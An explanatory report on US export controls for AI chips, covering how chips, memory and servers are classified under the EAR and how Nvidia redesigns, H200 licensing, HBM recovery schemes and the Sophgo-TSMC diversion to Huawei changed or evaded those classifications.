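# How AI export controls are avoided by changing the legal category of chips, buyers, computing services and models

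## What do AI export controls cover, and how does something get its legal category?

Export controls are laws that require a government's permission before certain goods, software or technical knowledge may leave a country or pass to certain people. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces most of the controls that affect AI. Its rules, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), govern items with both civil and military uses. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives BIS its powers.

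Since October 2022 the EAR has restricted the processors that train and run advanced AI models, the computers that contain those processors, the machines for making advanced chips, and related software and technology. The controls also cover high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that sits beside an AI processor and feeds it data quickly. China is the main target. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) extended the controls a year later because, it said, models trained on such chips can improve the design and use of weapons of mass destruction, advanced weapons systems and surveillance tools.

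Separate controls, rather than a single ban on "AI", restrict what can go to China. Each control applies only when the facts fit its written description of an item, a recipient, a place, a use or an act.

### The questions that decide whether a deal needs a licence

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 732*, which guides exporters through the rest of the EAR, lists five questions: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, what they will do with it, and what else they do. The last question concerns conduct such as financing or freight forwarding for a weapons programme, and it plays little part in AI cases. AI cases depend more on whether the act is an export, a reexport or an in-country transfer in the first place.

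The Commerce Control List determines an item's legal category, and each entry on it has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). ECCN 3A090 covers advanced AI chips and 4A090 covers the computers that contain them. Some products with the same performance fall under other entries, for instance because they also encrypt data, so in 2023 BIS added paragraphs ending in ".z" to nine ECCNs to identify them. An item that is subject to the EAR but matches no entry is classed as "EAR99" and usually ships without a licence.

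Exporters classify items themselves. They can ask BIS to do it but don't have to, and an exporter who gets the classification wrong still has to obtain any licence the EAR requires. One commenter told BIS that only a small group of people, expert in both the EAR and semiconductors, could fully understand the October 2022 rule. BIS disagreed but rewrote 3A090 to simplify the calculations. BIS has since reversed the burden of proof for foundries (factories that make chips to other companies' designs) and packaging companies. When they export certain advanced logic chips, the chips are legally presumed to be 3A090 chips for data centres unless the company can show otherwise.

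Whether an item needs a licence also depends on its destination. Each ECCN lists reasons for control, such as national security or regional stability, and the Country Chart shows which reasons trigger a licence requirement for each country. China belongs to Country Group D:5, the EAR's list of countries under a US arms embargo, and the AI chip rules usually name that group together with Macau. An export that only transits a third country legally counts as an export to its final destination.

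An export can require a licence because of who the recipient is, even when the destination alone would not require one. BIS keeps an Entity List of organisations that face extra licence requirements, and the AI chip rules also apply to buyers outside China if they, or their ultimate parent companies, are headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau. End-use controls require a licence because of what an item will be used for, such as a missile programme or a supercomputer in China. Restrictions on recipients and uses can apply to any item subject to the EAR, including EAR99 goods, so a chip that falls outside 3A090 may still need a licence.

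The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734* defines an export as a shipment or transmission out of the United States, and a reexport as one from one foreign country to another. An in-country transfer is a change in an item's end use or end user within a single foreign country. Disclosing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national also counts, even inside the United States. None of these definitions mentions renting time on a computer abroad, in which case the customer doesn't take delivery of anything.

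A transaction that requires a licence can still go ahead if it qualifies for a licence exception or if the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) approves it. BIS decides applications under a published review policy, which may be a presumption of approval, a presumption of denial or a case-by-case review. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved Nvidia's H200, its equivalents and less advanced chips from presumed denial to case-by-case review for customers in China and Macau, subject to conditions that include testing by an independent US laboratory. The change covers only exports from the United States. Shipping the same H200 to the same customer from a warehouse in a third country is a reexport, so the presumption of denial still applies.

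### How the EAR measures a chip

Whether a chip belongs in 3A090 depends largely on two numbers. Total processing performance (TPP) measures computing power:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of the operation

The bit length is the number of binary digits in each value the chip works on. Chips can do more operations per second on shorter values, so multiplying by the bit length puts different modes on one scale. The EAR takes the highest result. Nvidia's H100, a widely used data-centre chip, performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832, or about 15,800. In 16-bit mode it does half as many operations on values twice as long, so the product is the same.

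The 1,979 figure is for "dense" calculations, which process every value. Manufacturers often advertise a number twice as high, assuming that the chip can skip some of the zeros in its data. The EAR uses the dense figure.

The second number relates computing power to size:

Performance density = TPP ÷ relevant chip area in square millimetres

The H100's processor measures about 814 square millimetres, which gives it a performance density of roughly 19.4. A small chip can have a low TPP but a high performance density, so the density measure covers chips that TPP alone would miss.

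Both numbers come from a chip's specification, so a designer can aim for them. TPP doesn't measure how fast a chip can fetch data from memory, which is often the bottleneck in running large models. BIS seems to have recognised this by January 2026, because its gentler review policy covers only chips with both a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

### Chips made outside the United States

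Nvidia designs its chips in California, but factories in Taiwan make most of them. Ordinary US export rules would mostly not apply to a chip shipped from Taiwan to Malaysia, but the foreign direct product rule extends them to many foreign-made items. An item is subject to the EAR if it is the direct product of specified US technology or software, or if it comes from a plant where an essential piece of equipment, including testing equipment, is itself such a product. The version for AI chips covers items under 3A090, 4A090 and the related .z entries, whatever their destination. Since the leading chip factories all depend on American tools or design software, very few advanced AI chips fall outside it. Being subject to the EAR puts an item under BIS's jurisdiction, but whether a particular shipment needs a licence still depends on the questions above.

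The *de minimis* rule deals with foreign-made goods that contain controlled American parts. If those parts make up 25 percent or less of the product's value, the product is generally outside the EAR under this rule. The limit is 10 percent for a short list of embargoed countries, which includes Iran but not China. For example, a German-made machine that sells for $100,000 and contains $20,000 worth of controlled US components would be subject to the EAR if shipped to Iran, but not, under this rule, if shipped to China. Some goods get no allowance, including certain chipmaking machines that contain a US-origin chip and are bound for China. Even when a product is within the limit, the exporter must still check the foreign direct product rule.

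### "Is informed" letters

BIS can also impose a licence requirement by writing to one company. Exporters call this an "is informed" letter, after the wording of the regulations. For example, Part 734 lets BIS tell a person, by specific notice, that certain foreign-made items are subject to the EAR and need a licence. Only two senior officials can give or direct that notice. They may do so orally, but a signed written version must follow within two working days.

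BIS can impose a licence requirement faster by sending a company a letter than by publishing a rule. Nvidia disclosed in a securities filing that the government had notified it in August 2022 of a new licence requirement for sales of its A100 and H100 chips to China and Russia, six weeks before the first public rule on AI chips. But the published regulations then don't include every obligation in force. A company may need a licence for a product that its competitor can ship freely, at least until the competitor gets a letter too. A company that has received no letter must still comply with all other export controls.

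### The main rules by date

BIS has revised the controls often enough that the date of a transaction can decide whether it was lawful.

- October 2022: BIS created the first ECCNs for AI chips and the computers containing them, along with end-use controls on supercomputers and advanced chipmaking.
- October 2023: BIS rewrote 3A090, covered more countries and added the headquarters test, with effect from 17 November.
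- December 2024: the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) extended the controls to more foreign-made chipmaking equipment and to HBM.
- January 2025: the Bureau of Industry and Security issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips and some model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), and a separate rule on checks by foundries and packaging companies.
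- May 2025: BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule.
- January 2026: BIS opened case-by-case review for exports of the H200 and comparable or weaker chips to China.
- May 2026: BIS confirmed that the headquarters test remained in force despite the 2025 announcement, as Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains.
- November 2026: the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) brought in a licence requirement for chips bound for data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese-headquartered companies.

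The May 2026 entry concerns a licence requirement for some chips that the AI Diffusion Rule had moved from one section of the EAR to another. According to Holland & Knight (2026), BIS received questions about whether the older requirement still applied after the decision not to enforce the new rule, and BIS said it did. The November 2026 rule formally rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the ECCN for model weights, but Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that it kept the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for AI chips.

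### Avoidance and evasion

Restricted users have obtained controlled AI capability by several routes, each of which changes the answer to one or more of the legal questions. The last route in the table, distillation, means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger one.

| Route | Question | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Chips designed to sit below a threshold | What is it? | The chip's specification |
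| Hardware split into parts | What is it? | The unit that the exporter classifies |
| Purchase through a subsidiary | Who receives it, and where? | The company and country on the order |
| Rented computing power | Is there an export, reexport or transfer? | The hardware stays put and the customer connects to it |
| Distillation | What is it, and is there an export? | Only a model's outputs cross the border |

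Any of these can be lawful or unlawful, depending on the facts and the date. Avoidance arranges a transaction so that a rule does not apply, while evasion breaks a rule that does apply, usually by concealment. A manufacturer that builds a slower chip has changed the product, whereas a trader who puts a slower chip's label on a fast one has misrepresented it. The EAR leaves room for avoidance, since Part 732 tells exporters that they have no obligations under the EAR if neither their item nor their activity is subject to it. The EAR is strict about evasion, and General Prohibition Ten even bars proceeding with a transaction knowing that someone else has broken the rules or is about to.

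People disagree about where the line between avoidance and evasion falls. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said in its press release on the November 2026 rule, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), that it aimed to stop companies from using remote computing to circumvent existing restrictions. (BIS now calls AI "super intelligence", under an executive order.) "Circumvent" could describe either avoidance or evasion. In the rule, BIS also makes assertions about the legal status of earlier data-centre deals that gave Chinese-headquartered companies remote access. Morrison Foerster call those assertions "contestable". If BIS is right, some of what the industry treated as avoidance before 19 November 2026 may already have been a violation.

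## How have chips been designed or labelled to fall outside the controls?

Each time the US government tightened its limits, in October 2022, October 2023 and April 2025, Nvidia redesigned its chips for China so that they fell just below the new limits. But in January 2026 the government began to consider licences for the H200, a much more powerful chip than any of the China versions it had blocked.

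### October 2022: a slower link

The original 3A090 covered a chip only if its TPP was 4,800 or more and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more, counting all its connections except those to memory. A chip below either limit fell outside 3A090, however far it exceeded the other.

Nvidia's A100 had a TPP of 4,992 and a 600 GB/s link, so it needed a licence. About a month after the rule came out, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same computing power and a 400 GB/s link. In 2023 it likewise made the H800 by cutting the H100's link from 900 GB/s to 400 GB/s. Nvidia said that the A800 met the government's "clear test for reduced export control" and that nobody could program it to exceed the limit. The second point mattered because 3A090 also covered chips that could be programmed to reach 600 GB/s.

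The link limit had a technical rationale, because training a large model spreads the work over thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, and a slow link leaves them idle. But Nvidia had slowed only the direct link between chips in the same server, and the network between servers ran as fast as before. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, reported in December 2024 that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. Its engineers set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing blocks to manage communication. DeepSeek therefore lost some computing power to the slower link and had to do a good deal of engineering, but V3 was still one of the strongest open models of its day.

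### October 2023: performance density and the H20

A year later BIS dropped the link test and added one for performance density, which it said would prevent future workarounds. Under the new 3A090, a data-centre chip needs a licence or licence exception for China if it fits any row of this table.

| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
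| 3A090.b | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

The A800 and H800 both fit the top row. Most of the rule took effect after 30 days. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) defended the short notice by pointing to 2022, when it said a six-month delay would have given Chinese users time to stockpile. But six days after BIS announced the rule, the government told Nvidia that the requirement for its strongest data-centre chips applied immediately.

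Paragraph b created a middle tier of weaker chips, just below BIS's main limit. BIS added a licence exception, Notified Advanced Computing, that let exporters send these chips to China if they notified BIS in advance and BIS didn't object. BIS could then at least see which ones were being exported.

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, fell below the middle tier as well. Its published specification gives 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, and it uses a processor of the same size as the H100's, about 814 square millimetres:

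TPP = 296 × 8 = 2,368

Performance density = 2,368 ÷ 814 ≈ 2.9

The H20's TPP of 2,368 is just under the third row's threshold of 2,400, and its density of 2.9 is under the fourth row's 3.2, so neither row applies. If the chip had been 1.4 percent faster, its TPP would have passed 2,400, where the density limit drops to 1.6, and it would have been in 3A090.b.

Nvidia designed two smaller chips for China at the same time, and each avoids the thresholds in the table in a different way. The L20 has a TPP of about 1,910 and a density of about 3.1, again just under 3.2. The L2 has a much higher density of about 5.2, but its TPP is roughly 1,540, and 3A090 doesn't apply below 1,600 at any density.

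### Why the H20 was still good at running models

The H20 has about 15 percent of the H100's computing power. That is a severe handicap for training a large model from scratch. It matters less for running a finished model, because the chip has to read the model's weights from memory for every token (a word or part of a word) it generates.

| Chip | TPP | Link (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
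| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | about 2,000 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | about 2,000 |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | 3,350 |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | 3,350 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 4,000 |
| H200 | about 15,800 | 900 | 4,800 |

A model with 70 billion weights, each stored in 8 bits, fills 70 gigabytes. An H100 can read the whole model about 48 times a second (3,350 ÷ 70), and an H20 about 57 times (4,000 ÷ 70). Those are also the most tokens per second that each chip could generate for a single user, so the H20's limit is almost a fifth higher than the H100's. The advantage shrinks when a server handles many users together, because one pass through the weights then serves all of them and computing power becomes the bottleneck. Processing a long prompt also depends mostly on computing power.

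None of the 2023 limits applied to memory bandwidth. BIS had also removed its test of link speed, so Nvidia could give the H20 the full 900 GB/s link that it had reduced in the H800.

### April 2025: limits on bandwidth

The government closed this gap by letter. In April 2025, Nvidia disclosed that it now needed a licence to send China the H20 or any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its link bandwidth or a combination of the two. Nvidia said the government had cited the risk that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. AMD, Nvidia's main US rival, disclosed a similar requirement for its MI308. Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter before it needed the licence, and it took a $4.5 billion charge, mostly for stock it could no longer sell.

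BIS didn't publish the thresholds, but the *Financial Times* reported that Intel had told its Chinese customers that a chip would need a licence if its memory bandwidth reached 1,400 GB/s, the bandwidth of its other connections reached 1,100 GB/s, or the two together reached 1,700 GB/s. Nvidia soon had a new server card for China that fit these limits, the RTX Pro 6000D. Reuters reported in August 2025 that its memory bandwidth was 1,398 GB/s.

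By then the H20 was back on sale, at least in principle. Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* describes how the Trump administration reversed itself three months after halting exports of a chip "specially designed to meet U.S. export limits for China". Exports still needed licences, but the government now said it would grant them. Officials told Nvidia they expected 15 percent of the revenue. Chinese authorities then questioned Nvidia about alleged security flaws in the H20, which Nvidia denied, and discouraged companies from buying it. H20 sales in the quarter to late October 2025 were about $50 million.

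### Gaming cards and the data-centre test

Graphics cards for video games use much the same technology as AI chips, and sometimes the same silicon. BIS didn't want to license every gaming computer, so a note to 3A090 exempts chips that are not "designed or marketed for use in datacenters", provided their TPP is below 4,800. The density limits apply only to data-centre chips.

Nvidia's L4 and GeForce RTX 4070 Ti use the same processor design, AD104, which measures about 295 square millimetres. The L4 is a low-power server card with a TPP of about 1,940 and a density of 6.6, which puts it in 3A090.a. The RTX 4070 Ti draws far more power and runs faster, with a TPP of about 2,560 and a density of 8.7, but it falls outside 3A090 because Nvidia designed it for gamers and sells it to them.

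A chipmaker's own choices therefore help decide a chip's legal category, and some of those choices have commercial motives that predate the controls. In 2017 Nvidia changed the licence for its GeForce driver software to bar most use in data centres, which pushed business customers towards its more expensive server cards. That restriction now supports the claim that GeForce cards are not for data centres.

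The exemption ends above a TPP of 4,800, and Nvidia has also made gaming cards for China that fall below that limit. The RTX 4090 has a TPP of about 5,290. Nvidia replaced it in China with the RTX 4090 D, which has fewer active processing blocks and a TPP of about 4,710. The RTX 5090 has a TPP of about 6,700, and its Chinese version, the 5090 D, has a TPP of 4,750. After the April 2025 letter, Nvidia released another version, the 5090 D V2, with its memory bandwidth cut from 1,792 GB/s to 1,344 GB/s.

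Some gaming cards have ended up in servers anyway. In late 2023 Wccftech and other hardware news sites published pictures of Chinese workshops that took RTX 4090 cards apart and rebuilt them with slimmer coolers, so that several could fit side by side in a server. The pictures are good evidence of the practice, but they don't show its scale. The cards are poor substitutes for data-centre chips in large training runs, because an RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes of memory against the H100's 80 and lacks Nvidia's fast direct link between chips.

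The data-centre test depends on how the maker designed and marketed the chip, so an exempt card keeps its classification even if a buyer later installs it in a server. This can happen without anyone misdescribing the card on the shipping papers. Other rules can still apply to that buyer, including the end-use control on supercomputers.

### January 2026: licences for the H200

President Trump announced in December 2025 that he would allow sales of the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The rule that followed allows case-by-case review of licence applications for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. It kept the H200 under export classification 3A090, so every sale still needs a licence.

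This time BIS set the limits to fit existing products. It named the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The MI325X only just qualifies, with a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000 GB/s. Nvidia's B200, from the next generation, has a TPP of about 36,000 and doesn't qualify.

The Bureau of Industry and Security requires the laboratory test to take place in the United States before each shipment leaves, though the laboratory may check a sample instead of every chip. Because TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, the chips must enter the United States before they can go to China, and they incur a 25 percent tariff on the way.

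There is also a volume cap. The total computing power of a product exported to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the maker has shipped to US customers for use in the United States. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s at home, it could send up to 500,000. The exporter must certify that Chinese orders won't delay American ones or take factory capacity away from them. Although BIS doesn't say so explicitly, the cap also excludes chips made only for China, such as a new version of the H800, because with no US sales their export limit would be zero.

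The remaining conditions concern who uses the chips. Buyers must not be military users or appear on the Entity List, and they must screen their own customers so that such users can't rent the hardware remotely. The exporter must give BIS a list of intended remote users from China and six other countries. A buyer that rents out computing power needs BIS's agreement to transfer model weights trained on the chips to anyone not disclosed in the licence application. BIS would have trouble checking much of this once the chips were in a Chinese data centre.

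BIS said the change was necessary to secure the national security benefits of US leadership in AI. Lawmakers from both parties were less sure. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said that if Nvidia sold its chips freely to the Chinese Communist Party, the party would probably overtake the United States in AI (Nextgov, *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200*, 2026).

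### What the government approved and what arrived

In November 2026 Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power in the Export Control Reform Act to publish licensing data that BIS normally keeps confidential. According to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and BIS had approved more than 879,000, about a quarter. The committee also alleged that Nvidia had proposed to sell through "possible chip-smuggling fronts".

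The approvals ran from December 2025 to May 2026 and covered Nvidia and AMD chips. Tencent was approved for 150,000, Alibaba for 75,000, Baidu for 43,000 and the carmaker BYD for 4,000, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). All four are on the Pentagon's list of companies it says have ties to the Chinese military. Together they account for 272,000 of the 879,000 chips approved, but the records mark the entries "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). Chris McGuire, a former US official, said it was "astonishing" that such companies had received over 30 percent of the chips sent to China. That percentage is right for approvals but doesn't describe deliveries.

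Accounts differ on how carefully BIS reviewed the applications. The Commerce Department said the January rule imposes significant additional national security requirements. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, had pressed staff to speed up the approvals.

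Far fewer chips arrived than BIS had approved. Kessler told Congress in July 2026 that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s so far, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reported that by August Tencent and TikTok owner ByteDance had each received about 10,000 H200s, though the US had cleared up to 100,000 for each company.

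Beijing was the main obstacle. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) explains that Beijing wanted Chinese companies to buy from domestic chipmakers and set up its own case-by-case import licences. Each company had to keep most of its US allowance outside the mainland, but regulators let companies ship H200s to Hong Kong. BIS has treated Hong Kong as part of China since 2020, so under US law a chip delivered there has been exported to China, even though it hasn't yet entered the mainland for Chinese customs purposes.

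AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) cites a Reuters report that around 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong by November while Beijing withheld approval for large-scale imports. Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed data-centre products to China in the quarter to 25 October. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, that would be about 80,000 chips, so either the Hong Kong stock includes many chips that Nvidia hadn't yet booked as sold, or the 600,000 estimate is too high. Kress added that Nvidia had stopped shipping these products to China and had no current plans to resume, but she didn't give a reason.

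### Compliance or circumvention?

Nvidia has consistently said that it follows the rules as written. It described the RTX 4090 D as fully compliant and said it had consulted the government extensively while developing it. The 2023 rule gives this view some support, because BIS chose the limits, created a notification tier for chips just below them, and left chips below that tier unrestricted. Nvidia published the H20's specification and sold the chip under its own name, so it concealed nothing and, on the definitions used here, did not evade the controls.

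Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, thought such redesigns defeated the purpose of the controls. In December 2023 she warned chipmakers that if they redesigned a chip around a particular threshold in a way that enabled AI, "I'm going to control it the very next day." The government did not control the H20 until sixteen months after her warning, under a new president.

The two views fit different chips. BIS justified the controls largely by what China could do with models trained on advanced chips. By that standard, the H800 was close to a complete workaround, since it kept all of the H100's computing power and DeepSeek trained a leading model on it. The H20 came much closer to real compliance because it had 85 percent less computing power than the H100. It became a problem for the controls as running models grew more important, both for serving users and for newer training methods in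 which a model learns from large amounts of its own output. In 2023, BIS could have limited memory bandwidth, which affects how fast a chip can run models, but it did not.

Within eight months of stopping the H20, BIS began approving the H200 for China, although it has nearly seven times the H20's computing power and 20 percent more memory bandwidth. This makes it harder to argue that the H20's capabilities justified stopping it. BIS can defend the approvals by pointing to the licence conditions, which never applied to the H20 when Nvidia could sell it freely. But those conditions govern how a buyer may use the H200, which is still far more capable than the chip the government had called a supercomputer risk.

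## What happens when controlled hardware is split into parts?

A company that can't import an AI server may still be able to import some of its parts, or the machines for making them. The EAR classifies a part separately from the finished product, so the part's legal category can change when someone builds it into something larger or takes it out. The controls on complete AI processors mostly still apply after such a change, but those on high-bandwidth memory, bare processor dies and spare parts for chipmaking machines have been weaker.

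### From die to server

A processor starts as a die, a bare piece of silicon cut from a wafer. In an H100, the die sits beside five working stacks of HBM. A packaging plant joins them into a single package, which is what most people mean by "the chip". The package goes onto a board with power circuits and connectors. A typical AI server holds eight of these packages, along with ordinary processors, storage and networking equipment.

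| Part | Classification on its own | What happens at the next level up |
|---|---|---|
| Processor die | 3A090.a or .b, if it is fast enough | The performance of the whole package counts |
| HBM stack | 3A090.c | The memory has no separate classification inside a processor package |
| Package | 3A090.a or .b, if it is fast enough | Its controls carry up to the board |
| Board | 4A090 or a .z entry, if any chip on it meets the 3A090 limits | Its controls carry up to the server |
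| Server | 4A090 or a .z entry, on the same test | – |

The .z entries matter most for servers, because most servers encrypt data and some encryption products normally ship to China without a licence. The 2022 rule already applied the AI chip controls to encryption products containing an advanced AI chip, but their classification numbers looked the same as those of other encryption products. Since 2023, a server with such a chip has been classified under 5A002.z or 5A992.z, so a freight company can see from the number that the AI chip controls apply.

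Taking a server apart doesn't remove these controls, so an H100 removed from one is still a 3A090.a chip. But whether 4A090 covers a server depends on the performance of each chip, not the total. A server with eight H20s stayed outside 4A090 because no single chip reached the limit, even though their combined TPP of 18,944 is higher than that of one H100.

Some traders ship the hardware whole under a false description. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) describes servers that the shipper falsely declared as electric components. This is ordinary evasion and does not depend on how the EAR classifies parts.

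### High-bandwidth memory

Before December 2024, the AI chip controls had no entry for HBM on its own. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) created one, 3A090.c, to stop China from using imported memory in its own AI chips. The entry covers stacks with a memory bandwidth density above 2:

Memory bandwidth density = memory bandwidth in GB/s ÷ area of the stack in square millimetres

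The H100 gets its 3,350 GB/s of memory bandwidth from five stacks, or 670 GB/s each. A stack covers about 120 square millimetres, so its bandwidth density is about 5.6 GB/s per square millimetre, nearly three times the limit.

Exporters need a licence to send this memory to China, or to a company elsewhere whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China. By default, BIS refuses licences for buyers headquartered in China and approves them for foreign companies' operations there.

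The control applies to HBM exported separately, but not to HBM in the same package as a processor if processing is the package's dominant function. Memory packaged with only the small interface chip that controls the stack is still covered. BIS reasoned that the controls on the finished product would be sufficient, and for the same reason it created no .z entries for HBM. This works when the processor is powerful, but a package with a weak processor can fall below all the limits in 3A090.a and .b however much memory it contains, as the H20 did.

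BIS tried to stop memory from going missing on its way to a packaging plant. A licence exception allows US and allied companies to send slower HBM, with a density below 3.3, to packaging plants in China. The designer of the finished chip must buy the memory without going through a distributor, and the exporter must ship it straight to the plant. If the plant doesn't belong to a US or allied company, it must return the finished packages to the exporter, who counts the memory units in them. If the count is off by more than 1 percent, the exporter must stop further shipments until it resolves the discrepancy, and if it can't, it must report the discrepancy to BIS within 60 days. These checks end before the finished package reaches its buyer, who could remove the memory.

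### Reports of recovered memory

The research firm SemiAnalysis said in April 2025 that this was already happening. According to a passage quoted in the SemiWiki forum thread *Hei, where did you learn that trick Faraday?*, Samsung's distributor CoAsia was supplying HBM2E, an older type of HBM, to the Taiwanese design company Faraday. Faraday had another company package the memory with a cheap processor die and shipped the result to China, where customers could remove the memory. SemiAnalysis called the shipments "technically allowed". It alleged more tentatively ("We think") that the packages were made to come apart easily.

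More reports appeared in November 2026. The Information's *How Smugglers Get Expensive Memory Chips to China from South Korea* describes a technique that had "begun to catch on among smugglers". TechRadar's *Smugglers are reportedly soldering top-tier HBM onto deliberately useless processors* adds that the memory comes from Samsung and SK Hynix, and that workshops in Shenzhen remove it from the packages. HardverFokusz's *Kína trükkös módszerrel kerüli meg a HBM-tilalmat* (2026), a Hungarian account, mentions a route through Hong Kong and a high failure rate during removal.

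The November coverage looks like several versions of one investigation, so it shouldn't count as several confirmations. SemiAnalysis described much the same method eighteen months earlier, which makes the story more credible. But no court case, seizure or published examination of one of the packages supports either account, and neither provides enough evidence to estimate how much memory has reached China this way.

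The prices at least suggest a motive. HardverFokusz says a smuggled unit of HBM3E, a recent type, costs $4,000, up from a few hundred dollars a year earlier. If a unit is one stack, the memory for a processor with eight stacks would cost $32,000, about as much as a whole H200 at the price assumed earlier. A recovery workshop could ruin many stacks and still make money. HardverFokusz attributes the demand to China's weak production, and says only 20 to 30 percent of the HBM3E made by the Chinese manufacturer CXMT works.

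It is less clear that the method is lawful. Tom's Hardware's *AI chip smugglers exploit trade control loophole to bring banned HBM* calls the packages "legal exports" and the people behind them smugglers, and both descriptions can't be right. The rule itself gives BIS at least three arguments:

- The exclusion covers only packages whose dominant function is processing. If the processor is deliberately useless, it is hard to see how processing could be the dominant function.
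- The rule refers exporters to an older interpretation in Part 770 of the EAR, which lets the licence status of an assembled machine cover the parts inside it. The interpretation concerns normal and usual components, and warns against incorporation used "as a device to evade the requirement for a license".
- Memory that someone has removed from a package is a separate item again. Selling it to a chipmaker inside China would then be an in-country transfer, which needs a licence.

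An exporter who sold a working low-end processor with HBM without knowing that the buyer planned to take it apart would have a much better defence. Knowledge and purpose therefore matter more here than they did for the H20, which Nvidia sold to be used intact.

China also obtained a large amount of HBM before the control took effect. BIS announced the rule on 2 December 2024 but gave exporters until 31 December to comply with the HBM part. According to The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage*, SemiAnalysis estimated that Chinese companies stockpiled 13 million stacks, 11.4 million of them from Samsung, and that Samsung shipped 7 million in the last month. The 13 million stacks would be enough for about 1.6 million of Huawei's Ascend 910C processors. If the estimate is right, China probably obtained far more memory during the four weeks' notice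 than it has since from recovery workshops.

### Sophgo, TSMC and Huawei

Huawei designs AI processors under the name Ascend, but since 2020 US rules have barred foundries that rely on American technology from making its chips without a licence. In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes electronics apart for analysis, found a die made by TSMC inside an Ascend 910B and told TSMC, which informed the US government. Reuters reported that the die matched one TSMC had made for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer linked to the Bitcoin-mining company Bitmain, and that TSMC had stopped shipments to Sophgo.

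The House Select Committee on the CCP concluded in a 2026 report that Sophgo had ordered the dies as if they were its own products and then diverted them to Huawei. Sophgo denied doing any business with Huawei, and Huawei said it had made no chips through TSMC since the 2020 rules took effect. None of the companies has published the specifications Sophgo gave TSMC, so it isn't clear whether TSMC received false performance figures as well as a misleading account of the customer.

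The die alone probably needed a licence. A commonly published figure for the 910B is 320 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of 5,120, above the 4,800 limit that has applied to data-centre chips since November 2023. Before then, separate restrictions on Huawei required a licence if TSMC knew, or had reason to know, that Huawei was the real customer. Dividing the processor into parts made the order harder to recognise, but didn't make it legal. TSMC was making only the die, for a customer with no obvious connection to Huawei, and the memory and packaging came later.

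Estimates of the quantity differ:

- Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei bought about $500 million worth of wafers through Sophgo and received around 2.9 million dies, according to a news report reposted on SemiWiki. That works out at about $170 a die.
- The committee put the number at nearly three million, which is close enough to Patel's figure that it may not be independent.
- Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, reported in March 2025 that government officials had given a figure of more than two million.

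A year later, Notebookcheck reported that TechInsights had again found a TSMC die, this time in the newer Ascend 910C, along with Samsung memory. Each 910C uses two 910B dies, so 2.9 million dies would be enough for at most 1.45 million processors. US officials thought Huawei could make no more than about 200,000 advanced AI chips of its own in 2025, and at that rate the Sophgo dies equalled about seven years of production. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* gives a much higher estimate of China's capacity. It calculates that the Chinese foundry SMIC could make tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if it used all its advanced capacity for them. If SemiAnalysis is right, the TSMC dies gave Huawei a head start, and memory is now the main constraint.

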